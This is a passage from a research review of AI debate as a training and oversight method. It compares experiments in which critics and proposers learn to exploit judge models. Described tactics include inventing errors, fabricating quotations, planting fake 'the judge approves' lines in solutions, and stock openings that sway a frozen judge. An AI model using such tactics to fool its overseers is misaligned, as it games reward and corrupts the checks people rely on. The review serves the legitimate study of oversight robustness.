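In the invented table, $c$ and $w$ are 0.9 and 0.3 before hacking. If six of the eight solutions are correct, a correct one beats the average by 0.15. After the critic has hacked the judge, $c$ and $w$ are 0.3 and 0.1, and the margin falls to 0.05. This smaller training signal is harder to distinguish from noise, but it still favours correct solutions. The proposer learns only from the difference between $c$ and $w$, so it can keep learning even if the critic ruins the judge's accuracy, as long as the critic's attacks work a little better on wrong solutions than on right ones.

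Wells and colleagues similarly conclude from their runs that a proposer that expects to lose still does best by giving the best solution it can. They suggest that spurious critiques may be acceptable to someone who cares only about the proposals. But nothing in the reward keeps $c$ above $w$. If the critic finds an attack that works equally well on all solutions, the margin is zero and the proposer learns nothing from the verdicts. If polished wrong solutions survive the attack better than clumsy correct ones, training makes the proposer worse.

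### The critic's incentives and the last word

The team traced the spurious critiques to two features of the game. The first is the critic's incentive to attack correct solutions as well as wrong ones, since nothing rewards it for honesty. This matters most when the proposer is usually right. If 90% of solutions are correct and the judge rules correctly, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most about one debate in ten. To win more often, it has to get the judge to reject correct solutions.

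The second feature is a last-speaker advantage. The critic spoke last in both protocols, so the judge read its closing claim without a reply. In the two-turn protocol, the proposer could not answer the critic at all. Because the same behaviour appeared with both judges, Wells and colleagues regard it as a fault in the protocol and expect it to recur with other models and tasks. They suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. They are not sure that these patches would make the protocol sound, since each might only lead to a subtler failure.

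Their runs cannot show how much each feature contributed, because both protocols had both features. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues bears on the first. Their default prompt told the critic to be an "honest broker" that confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that change the answer. Another version told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Training rewarded critics that ignored the instruction to be honest, and afterward critics given either prompt behaved the same way, attacking and nitpicking whatever they saw.

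The reward also overrode bad instructions to proposers. Those prompted to give convincing wrong answers started with much lower accuracy, but training brought them to about the same peak as proposers with normal instructions. But a critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, because this won debates. The judge's verdicts got worse, yet the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did against a normally prompted critic. This matches what Wells and colleagues had seen with a different family of models.

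### Harder problems and a critic on a short leash

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below this and soon passed it, so for most of training the weaker model was supervising the stronger one.

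One set of weights played both proposer and critic. For each problem, the training system picked one turn at random and ran the debate once up to that turn. It then had the model write several alternatives for that turn, played each out to a verdict, and updated the weights using only those alternatives. In the basic two-turn debate, about half of each batch therefore trained the proposer and half the critic. The researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value because training two players was less stable.

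They compared debate with training on the known answers and with a single-player baseline, in which the same judge reads the proposer's solution with no critique. The highest accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on the known answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the known answers (2.1 of 4.7 points).

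After the peak, the baseline judge's MCC fell steadily while the reward kept rising, and the proposer's accuracy declined. In debate, the MCC took much longer to fall, and accuracy stayed near its highest level. This stability matters more than the 2.1-point difference when there are no known answers to show when to stop training.

The size of the peak advantage is uncertain. The baseline figure pools three runs, the debate figure pools four with different settings, and the figure for known answers comes from a single run. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

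Debate training used a lower learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the proposer's solutions, so at any given step the debating proposer had moved less towards whatever pleased the judge. This complicates the comparison after the peak, because some of the proposer's apparent resistance to hacking may only be a delay in hacking. Its accuracy plateaued rather than declining, which is evidence that delay isn't the whole explanation. A single-player run at the reduced learning rate would show how much of the difference comes from the critic.

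Simpler changes to the single-player setup did not help. In one, the judge had to pick the better of two solutions, but it chose on grounds other than correctness, which led to faster hacking. In another, the proposer had to write short numbered steps, and accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell quickly.

### What the unopposed proposer learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments into its solutions as if the judge or an opponent had already approved the argument. About 90% of its solutions contained such impersonations by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and unjustified shortcuts more often, and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed.

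In one of the published transcripts, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the question is how many orders are possible for typing the letters that remain. The proposer answered 128, which is $2^7$, counting one order for each possible set of leftovers among the first seven letters. It assumed that letter 9 always remains and comes first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive in the afternoon after some of the others are done. Each set of $k$ leftovers from the first seven letters therefore allows $k+2$ orders, and the total is 704.

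After reaching 128, the proposer also wrote lines for an imaginary critic and an imaginary judge. The imaginary critic said, "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." (Bob is the paper's name for the critic.) The imaginary judge found the answer correct and easy to follow. The real judge then restated the argument step by step, including the mistaken assumption about letter 9, and ruled for the proposer.

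During the baseline run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was frozen, so only the text it was reading had changed. The proposer had found a style of writing that led the judge to check less. This is a serious weakness in a judge that reasons before it rules, because the quality of its reasoning depends partly on the text it reviews.

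With a critic present, the judge kept checking solutions step by step. In one debate, the proposer minimised an expression by setting a quantity to the lowest value its derivation seemed to allow. The critic, in under 100 words, pointed out that the quantity could never take that value. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and ruled against the proposer. In another debate, the critic wrongly claimed that a correct solution mishandled a special case, and the judge checked the objection and dismissed it. Kenton and colleagues don't claim to know exactly why debate keeps the judge reliable, but these transcripts suggest that even a bad objection can help if it gives the judge a specific step to check.

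The researchers repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems, and the results help explain why hacking spreads so easily. The model trained on known answers now did worse on unseen problems, a sign that it had overfitted to the ones it practised on. The gap between rewards on practised and unseen problems widened much less for the model trained against the judge. The researchers' explanation is that mathematical skill is partly specific to each problem, whereas a weakness in the judge can be exploited on almost any of them. If so, a few hackable problems in a training set could teach a model to exploit the judge on the rest as well.

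### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues tested how well debate works with a less capable judge. They switched off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so it could no longer work through the problems itself. They then compared the single-player baseline, the two-turn debate, and a three-turn debate in which the proposer answers the critique.

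The weakened judge was most reliable in the three-turn debate and least reliable with no critic, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With three turns, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it was under the normal judge with two. In preliminary tests, the extra turn had not helped the normal judge, because its verdicts already stayed reliable without it. Under the weakened judge, the MCC started lower than in the normal two-turn debate but declined at about the same rate, so the researchers suggested that the rate of decline matters more for accuracy than the level.

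The comparison between two-turn and three-turn debates is also the closest the two experiments come to testing the last-speaker advantage. In the two-turn debate with the weakened judge, the critic fabricated quotations from the solution, claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and swayed the judge easily. When the proposer could reply, the judge focused more on the mathematics. In one three-turn debate, the critic vaguely urged the judge to look closely at a derivative. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge ruled for the proposer in four sentences.

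The rebuttal added a turn and moved the last word from the critic to the proposer, which used it in much the same way, turning to bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues call the result a tentative point in favour of longer debates, but say the later turns were not what they had hoped for. Wells and colleagues had found the clearest judge hacking in their longer protocol, where the extra turns ended with the critic. The number of turns seems to matter less than who has the last one, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this.

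In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debates between models with no debate training and found that debate had an advantage over consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. The weakened Flash Lite judge may still have been above that level.

Kenton and colleagues write that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang questions whether this gap matters or just the judge's ability. The two usually change together. The DeepMind team widened the gap when they weakened their judge, so faster hacking is consistent with either explanation.

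Wang tried to separate them by comparing pairings in which the judge was larger than the model in training. A judge with 3 billion parameters, six times larger than its model, lost half of its initial resistance to wrong answers after about 26 steps. A judge with 7 billion parameters, five times larger than its model, took about 90 steps to lose half. If the size gap were what counted, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. Across all twelve pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less deeply in the end (a rank correlation of −0.69).

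Wang acknowledges that twelve pairings are too few to rule out an effect of the gap. Only one pairing had a judge smaller than the model it supervised, and that judge could solve the problems about as well as the model. The debate experiments use judges much weaker than the debaters, so the gap may still matter there. A judge's measured ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on the task is a better guide for choosing it than its size relative to the debaters.

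### Word limits and what they cost

Only a tight length limit kept the critics in check in the DeepMind experiment. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. In their post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues attribute this partly to the order of play. The critic reads the solution before writing and can tailor its attack, whereas the proposer must write a solution that withstands any attack the critic might choose.

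This collapse differs from the result of Wells and colleagues, whose proposer kept improving under a dominant critic. The formula for the proposer's margin suggests why. Once a critic wins nearly every debate, $c$ and $w$ are both close to zero, so their difference is too. The proposer's few remaining wins may then depend on something other than correctness, such as a style that happens to weaken the critic's attack, and training would reinforce that instead.

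Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and each word over it increased a penalty. The limit did not apply to the proposer's solution or the critic's private reasoning. All three limits gave similar accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic claims, and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

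The researchers wanted the critic to act like a highly motivated defence attorney, looking for every real flaw and arguing as forcefully as possible. Even under the limits, the critics fell short of this. They pointed out real errors when there were any, and often correctly objected that the proposer had skipped steps. But they also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and insisted in capital letters that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

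A short critique may also leave out too much. Some errors take several steps to explain, and a critic with 100 words may have to omit the part that would convince a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues worry that the judge would then miss subtle flaws in the proposer's solutions, which debate is supposed to bring out. Since 50 words worked about as well as 150, the limits probably did little harm on competition problems, where one wrong step is often enough to refute an answer. Explaining a flaw in a long research report or a large piece of software could take far more words.

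Setting the limit is also hard without known answers. On a difficult task, a critic might win almost every debate because most of the proposals are bad.

### Why the two teams stress different things

Wells and colleagues present a proposer that improves while the judge gets worse, and suggest that the judge hacking may be their most important observation. Kenton and colleagues present debate as a way to reduce hacking. The experiments differed in several ways that could account for this:

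| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | MATH, largely solved by the debaters already | Harder competition problems, with room to improve |
| Hidden reasoning | Up to 768 tokens | No such limit |
| Critique | Up to 768 tokens, over 500 words | 50 to 150 words |
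| Accuracy without a critic | Rose throughout | Rose, then fell |
| Judge's verdicts in debate | Got worse | Stayed reliable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues think the difficulty of the problems matters most. The Qwen model had nearly mastered both solving MATH problems and judging solutions before training started. They think this is why Wells and colleagues had to limit its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, which artificially weakened the model. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, the model still had to learn to solve the problems and criticise solutions. They also used more capable models and updated all the parameters.

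This is plausibly part of the explanation, because a critic facing a proposer that makes few mistakes gains more by inventing mistakes than by looking for real ones. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind critics also dominated the game on hard problems, with strong models, until the researchers limited the length of their critiques. Wells and colleagues allowed critiques several times longer than the longest of those limits. Repeating their experiment with critiques limited to 100 words, or with harder problems and the same long critiques, would show which difference matters more.

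The teams also measured success differently. Wells and colleagues mainly measured the accuracy of the proposals, and by that measure their debates worked despite the hacking. Kenton and colleagues treated the judge's reliability as a result in its own right, because accuracy in the baseline fell along with it.

Both teams agree that a critic rewarded for persuading a fixed judge, with few restrictions on what it may write, will learn to exploit that judge. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws to exploit unless something in the training prevents it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which discusses both experiments, describes debate as a promising way to train models but preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge. The remedies the two teams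 tried or proposed change the rules of the debate or the debaters' rewards, but not the judge.

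## Training the judge alongside the debaters

If debaters learn to exploit a fixed judge, one response is to keep training the judge. Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham included this in a research agenda they drafted in 2023 for groups at New York University and Anthropic. In their version of debate, the judge, usually a person, would practise extensively on questions with known answers and could leave a debate undecided if neither side made a complete case.

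Bowman and Lanham set no rules for how the debaters should argue. They expected the debaters to learn what convinces the judge while the judge learned which norms lead to accurate verdicts. Michael and colleagues saw such a norm form among people. They told their judges the right answer after every debate so that the judges could adjust, but didn't instruct them to punish lies heavily. The judges still typically ruled firmly against any debater they caught in an obvious lie.

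### A fixed population that keeps changing

Ansh Radhakrishnan, who led the first language-model experiments on this agenda, quotes its main features in a progress update from Anthropic. Two of them are in tension, because the judge is supposed to learn from a fixed population of debaters, but the debaters train at the same time as the judge and so change with every update.

If the debaters are fixed while the judge trains, what the judge learns about their arguments stays true, but stronger debaters may later fool a judge that has only read weak ones. Training the judge and debaters together lets the judge see each improvement as it happens, but what it learns may be out of date by the time it has learned it.

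The draft was about nine months old when the update appeared, and Radhakrishnan advises against reading the draft too literally. "Fixed population" may mean only that the same models take part throughout, while their weights change. That would resolve the contradiction, but the population would no longer have the stability that made fixing it attractive.

Alternating training restores some of the stability, because the debaters stay fixed while the judge learns. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a strict version for a related game, in which a "faithful" model and a "sneaky" one present solutions to a verifier. Each round trains the two presenters first and then the verifier. Every model restarts from its original weights each round, so it adapts to its latest opponents without carrying over behaviour learned in earlier rounds. The presenters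 and the verifier train on separate halves of the data, so the verifier learns from problems the presenters have not trained on.

Another option is to save copies of the debaters at many stages and train the judge on debates from all of them. Old debaters stay in the collection as it grows, so the judge keeps practicing against them. The judge-first schedule that Arnesen and colleagues later chose is simpler. It meets the requirement for fixed debaters, but the judge and debaters no longer train at the same time.

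### Radhakrishnan's training loop

Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed partly because the models ignored their opponents' arguments and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore gave each side a single opening argument. Neither debater saw the other's argument, so each had to anticipate and answer the most obvious objections.

The debaters and the judge started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, Anthropic's leading model at the time. The task was the two-option version of QuALITY with the story hidden from the judge. Radhakrishnan used 1,586 questions for training and kept 500 for testing. Software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified ones.

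The published pseudocode describes one training episode roughly as follows:

1. The system draws a random question, and one model writes an argument for each answer.
2. The judge reads both arguments and produces a logit for each answer, which is the raw score that a model converts into a probability.
3. Each debater's reward is the logit for its own answer minus the logit for the other answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the debater on both arguments.
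4. On a random fraction of episodes, the judge also receives a supervised training example, with the question and both arguments as input and the correct answer as the target.
5. On those same episodes, a separate "blind" judge trains on the correct answer after reading only the question and the two options.

If $p$ is the judge's credence in answer A, the debaters' rewards are

$$r_A = \ell_A - \ell_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad r_B = -r_A$$

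where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the two logits. A credence of 0.75 gives debater A about 1.1 and debater B about −1.1. This is the log-odds reward, which produced weaker debaters than the plain credence when Arnesen and colleagues compared the two. It has no upper limit. Raising the judge's credence from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 2.3 to the reward, whereas under the plain credence it would add 0.009. A debater therefore has a strong incentive to keep working on a judge that it has already convinced.

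At first, a preference model, which predicts how people would rate a piece of text, also scored the debaters. Radhakrishnan later found that training gave similar results without this score.

The correct answer appears only in the judges' training examples, not in the debaters' reward. It still affects the debaters indirectly, because a judge trained on it will score their next arguments differently.

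Each pass of this loop produces two examples for the debaters and sometimes one for the judge. Since the judge and the debaters have no separate phases, the loop fits the definition of simultaneous training. Bowman's description of alternating iterations is compatible with this, because the pseudocode specifies when an example joins the training data but not when the weights change. The system could have collected a batch of debates, updated the debaters on it, and then updated the judge.

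The important variable in practice is how many updates the debaters receive before the judge changes. A judge that learns from every batch can start correcting for a debater's new trick almost as soon as it appears, but if the judge stays frozen for several hundred updates, debaters can keep benefiting from the trick that whole time. How fast the judge learns also depends on the fraction of episodes used to train it, which Radhakrishnan doesn't give.

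### The judge and the blind judge

Radhakrishnan tested both judges on the 500 held-out questions:

| Training step | Judge | Blind judge | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 |

Each figure for the judge is an average over debates by debaters from different stages of training. Every row uses the same collection of debaters, so the 4.6-point rise comes from the judge. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the gain came from the debaters. Radhakrishnan's figures come from one run on one reading task, and with 500 questions the first 1.6 points could easily be noise. The widening gap between the two judges is better evidence that the judge learned something.

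The blind judge controls for what the judge can work out without the debate. It was right about 67% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because Claude 2 recognised some of the stories or found one option more plausible from its wording. Training on correct answers could have strengthened either advantage, but the blind judge trained on the same questions and answers and did no better on new questions at step 50 than at step 0. The debate judge's improvement must therefore be related to the arguments.

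The control also addresses a danger that Michael and colleagues had raised. A judge about as capable as the debaters might learn to predict correct answers from its own knowledge and ignore the debate. Its verdict would then be the same whatever the debaters wrote, so they would learn nothing from the reward.

Comparing the trained judge with the blind judge doesn't show which part of the arguments the trained judge learned to use, because the blind judge sees none of them. An argument contains quotations from the story, reasoning about them, and perhaps signs that its author is defending a falsehood. Giving another judge only the verified quotations would show how much the reasoning contributes, and giving it one argument at a time would show whether the opposing case matters. Testing the trained judge on debaters built on a different model would show whether it had learned about arguments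 in general or only about Claude 2's.

One of the published debates is evidence against the simplest shortcut, which is to choose the side whose quotations the software has marked as verified. The question was whether a character called Dan had taken his companion Blote to a time machine factory or to a prison. The argument for the prison relied on a passage in which they pass through a barred door into a place where people "do time". The software had marked that quotation as unverified, while the argument for the factory had only verified ones. The judge still chose the prison.

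### Stronger debaters did not make the judge more accurate

Radhakrishnan measured the debaters' skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and Bowman reported a gain of about 100 points. A debater with that advantage should win about 64% of its debates against the original version. Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought the debaters were learning to find the best evidence for each answer.

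If debate works as intended, stronger debaters should make verdicts more accurate, perhaps most of all with a well-trained judge. Radhakrishnan plotted judge accuracy against the debaters' ratings and found no strong effect for any version of the judge. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were not capable enough, and so didn't count this heavily against debate.

Arnesen and colleagues did find an increase in accuracy a year later, perhaps because their debaters learned to quote much more of the story. Radhakrishnan's debaters quoted about the same amount throughout training, so they could not have raised accuracy this way. The experiments differ in enough other ways that this explanation is only plausible.

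Training the judge did help when the two sides were unevenly matched. Radhakrishnan paired debaters of different strengths and found that judge accuracy depended heavily on whether the stronger one was defending the correct answer. The judge from step 50 was noticeably less affected by this than earlier versions, though it could still improve a lot.

Bowman concluded in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the system as a whole got better at producing true answers even as the dishonest debater became more effective. The results support this, but they indicate that the improvement came from training the judge on known answers, and they don't show that competition between the debaters made the judge more accurate.

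### The stock opening

When Radhakrishnan published the update, a reader asked whether the debaters had started to trick the judge by writing in strange ways. Radhakrishnan hadn't seen any unreadable text of that kind, but described a simpler trick from the initial experiments, in which the judge was frozen.

In those runs, the debaters picked up stylistic habits that the judge favoured. For example, a debater defending the wrong answer opened every argument, whatever the story, by saying that the other answer might appear right "at first glance" but that "upon a closer look" the passage better supported its own answer. Once Radhakrishnan began training the judge in parallel, the habit stopped being a problem.

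The opening might have worked because it admits the main weakness of the debater's position, which is that the other answer looks right, and attributes that impression to careless reading. It also sounds like the result of a second, more careful reading, whether or not the debater has found any evidence.

A judge that learns from correct answers can discover that the phrase usually accompanies a wrong one. Suppose debaters use it in 80% of their arguments for wrong answers and 10% of their arguments for right ones. (These numbers are invented.) The judge now reads a debate in which only debater B uses it. If B is wrong, the chance of seeing the phrase from B and not from A is 0.8 × 0.9. If B is right, A is the one defending the wrong answer, and the chance is 0.1 × 0.2. For a judge that was undecided beforehand, the odds become

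$$\frac{P(\text{B is wrong})}{P(\text{B is right})} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.2} = 36$$

The judge should now assign a probability of about 97% to B being wrong. Under the log-odds reward, the phrase lowers B's reward by about 3.6, more than three times what B would gain by bringing an undecided judge to 75%. The debaters then have an incentive to drop the phrase or use it equally often on both sides. If they use it equally often, the phrase alone gives even odds and is no longer useful to the judge. A frozen judge can't make this correction because it gets no feedback on which of its verdicts were wrong.

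The updated judge's new rule is also a shortcut. It did no obvious harm here because it removed the habit it depended on. The debaters can still look for another cue that the judge hasn't learned about, and the judge and debaters may keep adapting to each other in cycles.

Radhakrishnan reports directly that debaters exploited a frozen judge and that the problem went away when the judge began to learn. The account is short and gives no counts, so it doesn't establish whether the judge learned to punish the phrase or just stopped rewarding it. Radhakrishnan expected that researchers would have to keep watching for judge hacking.

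### Later attempts at joint training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried joint training on QuALITY with a different form of debate. A prover claims that an answer is correct and breaks the claim into smaller ones. An estimator, whose role is similar to a judge's, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks one to break down further, ideally the one the estimator is most wrong about. When a claim is simple enough, larger models from OpenAI and Google check it and supply the label.

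The estimator updated after every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to these labels, and the prover updated every five iterations. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a clear trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. Guan and Hou started with models of 1 billion parameters and saw similar results with 3 billion and 8 billion. The largest run took four days to complete 120 iterations.

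Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that model size alone doesn't explain it. But their prover hardly moved from its starting point, and its smaller claims often had little connection to the larger ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether an estimator would keep up with an improving prover. For future attempts, they recommend training the estimator alone until it is calibrated, then training the prover against a frozen copy of the estimator, and only then updating both, with many estimator updates for each prover update.

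In some settings without a debate, joint training has worked better than freezing the verifier. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a generator solves problems and a verifier checks the solutions. When the researchers froze the verifier, the generator continued to improve but the verifier made more and more errors. Updating both gave better results on all five benchmarks. A fixed judge in a debate could also fall behind, even if nobody is trying to deceive it, because the arguments become harder to assess.

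### Questions without known answers

Radhakrishnan's judge could learn that the stock opening was a bad sign because every training question had a recorded correct answer. Nobody can provide such answers for the questions that debate is meant for, so under this method the judge must stay frozen on those questions while the debaters continue to train on its verdicts.

The debaters then train against a fixed judge again, so the problems of a fixed judge return. The judge has learned to resist the tricks that debaters used on the labelled questions. If the debaters find a new trick on the unlabelled questions, the judge has no labels from which to learn that the trick is associated with wrong answers.

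A judge can be updated without outside labels. In *J-Zero* (2026), a challenger writes increasingly difficult tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge scores the answers. All three adapt together without external data. Updating the judge avoids the problem of a frozen judge falling behind the other players. But if the judge shares an error with the other players, the system has no independent source of correct answers to reveal the mistake.

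Bowman and Lanham's approach depends instead on transfer. Bowman described training judges on every kind of question that people can check, then using them in a domain that is "significantly harder and more alien". He called it "a big open question" whether this works.

### The transfer test

Radhakrishnan proposed an experiment to find out. Researchers would train debaters and a judge in parallel on several tasks with reliable answers. If both improved on new questions from those tasks, the researchers would choose another task that neither had trained on. They would then freeze the judge and train debaters on the new task by self-play, using only the judge's verdicts as rewards. These debaters probably wouldn't share weights with the earlier ones. The researchers would know the answers to the new task but would use them only to measure accuracy.

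Ideally, the frozen judge becomes reliable on the new task as the debaters learn to argue about it well. If its accuracy fell as the debaters became more persuasive, its training would have failed to protect it from misleading arguments on tasks it wasn't trained on.

No published experiment appears to have run this test by late 2026. Arnesen and colleagues used the same reading task for the judge and the debaters, and Guan and Hou did the same for their prover and estimator. Kenton and colleagues never trained their judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) surveys the main earlier work that used debate to train models, and none of the experiments it lists tested a trained judge in this way.

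Part of the difficulty in 2023 was a shortage of suitable tasks, which Radhakrishnan called the biggest bottleneck. Each task needs reliable answers and a judge at a real disadvantage. QuALITY puts the judge at a disadvantage only while debates are short, because debaters who keep quoting will eventually show the judge the whole story. Bowman's group had just released a harder alternative, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But GPT-4 with web search got only 39% of them right, too few for it to serve as an expert debater. Models are much better now, so weak debaters are no longer a good reason to skip the test.

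The closest evidence concerns judges that compare two solutions without any debate. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model. On competition mathematics, all nine judges, built from three base models and three training methods, were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger models' answers.

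Singh and colleagues also compared a judge's accuracy on questions it had seen in training with its accuracy on new questions from the same dataset, using fresh answers for both. In 17 of 18 comparisons on the mathematics problems, the judge did worse on the new questions, by as much as 10.2 points. This may partly be because the judge had memorized the correct answers to the training questions, much as Radhakrishnan's blind judge learned its training questions without improving on others. Accuracy on familiar questions therefore does not reliably predict how a judge will do on other questions.

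The transfer test would be harder than this because it changes the whole task rather than the individual questions, and because its debaters would be learning to persuade the judge. The models in the study by Singh and colleagues never trained against their judges. But those judges had no opposing arguments to help them. The results are a reason to expect some loss of accuracy on a new task, but they can't show whether debate would make up for it.

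### Other ways to keep the judge up to date

#### Imitating human verdicts

Michael and colleagues suggested that a judge could learn from known answers, the credences of human judges, or a mixture of the two. People can judge any debate, so training on their verdicts could continue on questions without known answers. This training might also discourage the judge from relying on what it remembers, because a person who hasn't read the story has to rely on the debate.

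The disadvantage is that the judge learns people's mistakes too. Even after months of practice, the human judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions, according to Bowman. People without that practice do much worse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people read debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

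That is an improvement, but more than four in ten verdicts are still wrong, which makes them poor training targets. Verdicts given with high confidence were more reliable, and a weighted vote among several people reached 65.3% accuracy. A judge could therefore learn mainly from confident or combined verdicts, but this would require collecting many more of them.

After Bowman's talk, an audience member asked whether a debater's best strategy would be to hide its errors in people's blind spots. Bowman suspected that a careful judge would eventually stop falling for any fallacy after losing to it often enough, but conceded that if some flaws in human reasoning can't be corrected, "none of this works". Learning this way also requires questions with known answers, since a judge has to find out that it was wrong before it can learn from the mistake.

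#### Refreshing the judge

Developers could also freeze the judge for a while, collect new verdicts or known answers, retrain it and freeze it again. In support of this, Singh and colleagues found that judges trained from scratch on stronger models' answers were up to 7.6 points more accurate on such answers than judges trained on weaker models' answers. Continuing to train an existing judge on the stronger models' answers worked about as well as training from scratch for two of the three base models, but fell 3.3 points short for the third.

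The judge is still a fixed target between refreshes. Wang saw one judge lose half its resistance in about 26 steps, so a refresh every few hundred steps would have come much too late. Kenton and colleagues doubt that repeatedly updating the source of reward will keep working as models become more capable. They think debate has a better chance because the critic is as capable as the proposer and improves with it. The two approaches can be combined, and refreshing the judge could be useful in a debate whose critic has learned to exploit the judge.

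#### Using the strongest available model

A developer could instead use its most capable model as the judge. Experiments usually pick a weaker one to imitate people supervising systems that know more than they do. Kenton and colleagues think a previous-generation model would be a natural judge for its successor. But a developer that wants reliable verdicts now has no reason to use a weaker judge, as long as it trusts the stronger model.

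Labels, where available, can improve such a judge. Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train their debater model to classify a frozen proposer's solutions as right or wrong, and the model learned to do this accurately. This result doesn't show how the model would judge problems it can't solve.

A capable model doesn't always benefit from reading a debate. On the science and technology questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy started at about the same level and fell to 78.9%, although the drop was not statistically significant. Before choosing a strong model as judge, a developer would need to measure how debates affect that model's accuracy, using questions with known answers.

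## Judges that learn from debaters who do not argue their assigned side

A judge trained on questions with known answers can do well by noticing which debater has abandoned its assigned position, and so learn little about weighing arguments. This is easy with language models, because they are often bad at defending an answer they would mark as wrong, and sometimes they don't argue for it at all. It stops working once the debaters learn to argue both sides well.

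### What counts as abandoning a position

Suppose two debaters argue about why a captain in a story turned the ship around. The correct answer is that a storm had torn the sails, but one debater has to argue that the captain feared a mutiny. These invented lines show four ways to abandon that position:

| Form | What the debater writes |
|---|---|
| Refusing | "I can't argue for this answer because it would be misleading." |
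| Conceding | "The crew did complain, but I admit that the log points to the storm." |
| Switching sides | "The log mentions torn sails, so the storm must have forced the captain back." |
| Arguing feebly | "A mutiny may have played some part. Crews did sometimes rebel in those days." |

A debater can also try hard and lose. It might quote the first mate's threat to seize the wheel and argue that the captain turned back to calm the crew. The other debater then quotes a passage showing that the mate made the threat after the ship had turned. To reach the right verdict, the judge has to compare the quotations and work out the order of events. It could use the same skill when judging a more persuasive debater.

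Feeble arguing is the hardest form to classify, because a judge should rule against a side that offers no evidence. The classification depends on whether the judge bases its verdict on the evidence or on the debater's apparent lack of conviction. Rewriting the feeble speech in a confident tone, without adding evidence, would not change the verdict of a judge that weighs arguments, but it might change the verdict of one that relies on signs of doubt.

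Khan and colleagues found that debaters conceded much more often when they were assigned the wrong answer, even when the prompt told them not to. They call this a self-defeating bias and attribute it to training on human feedback, which encourages honesty.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose the debater with the wrong answer gives itself away in 40% of debates, and the debater with the right answer never does. These figures are invented. A judge that looks only for giveaways gets those debates right and guesses on the rest:

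$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 70\%$$

Debate training then cuts giveaways to 2%, and the same judge does barely better than chance:

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.5 = 51\%$$

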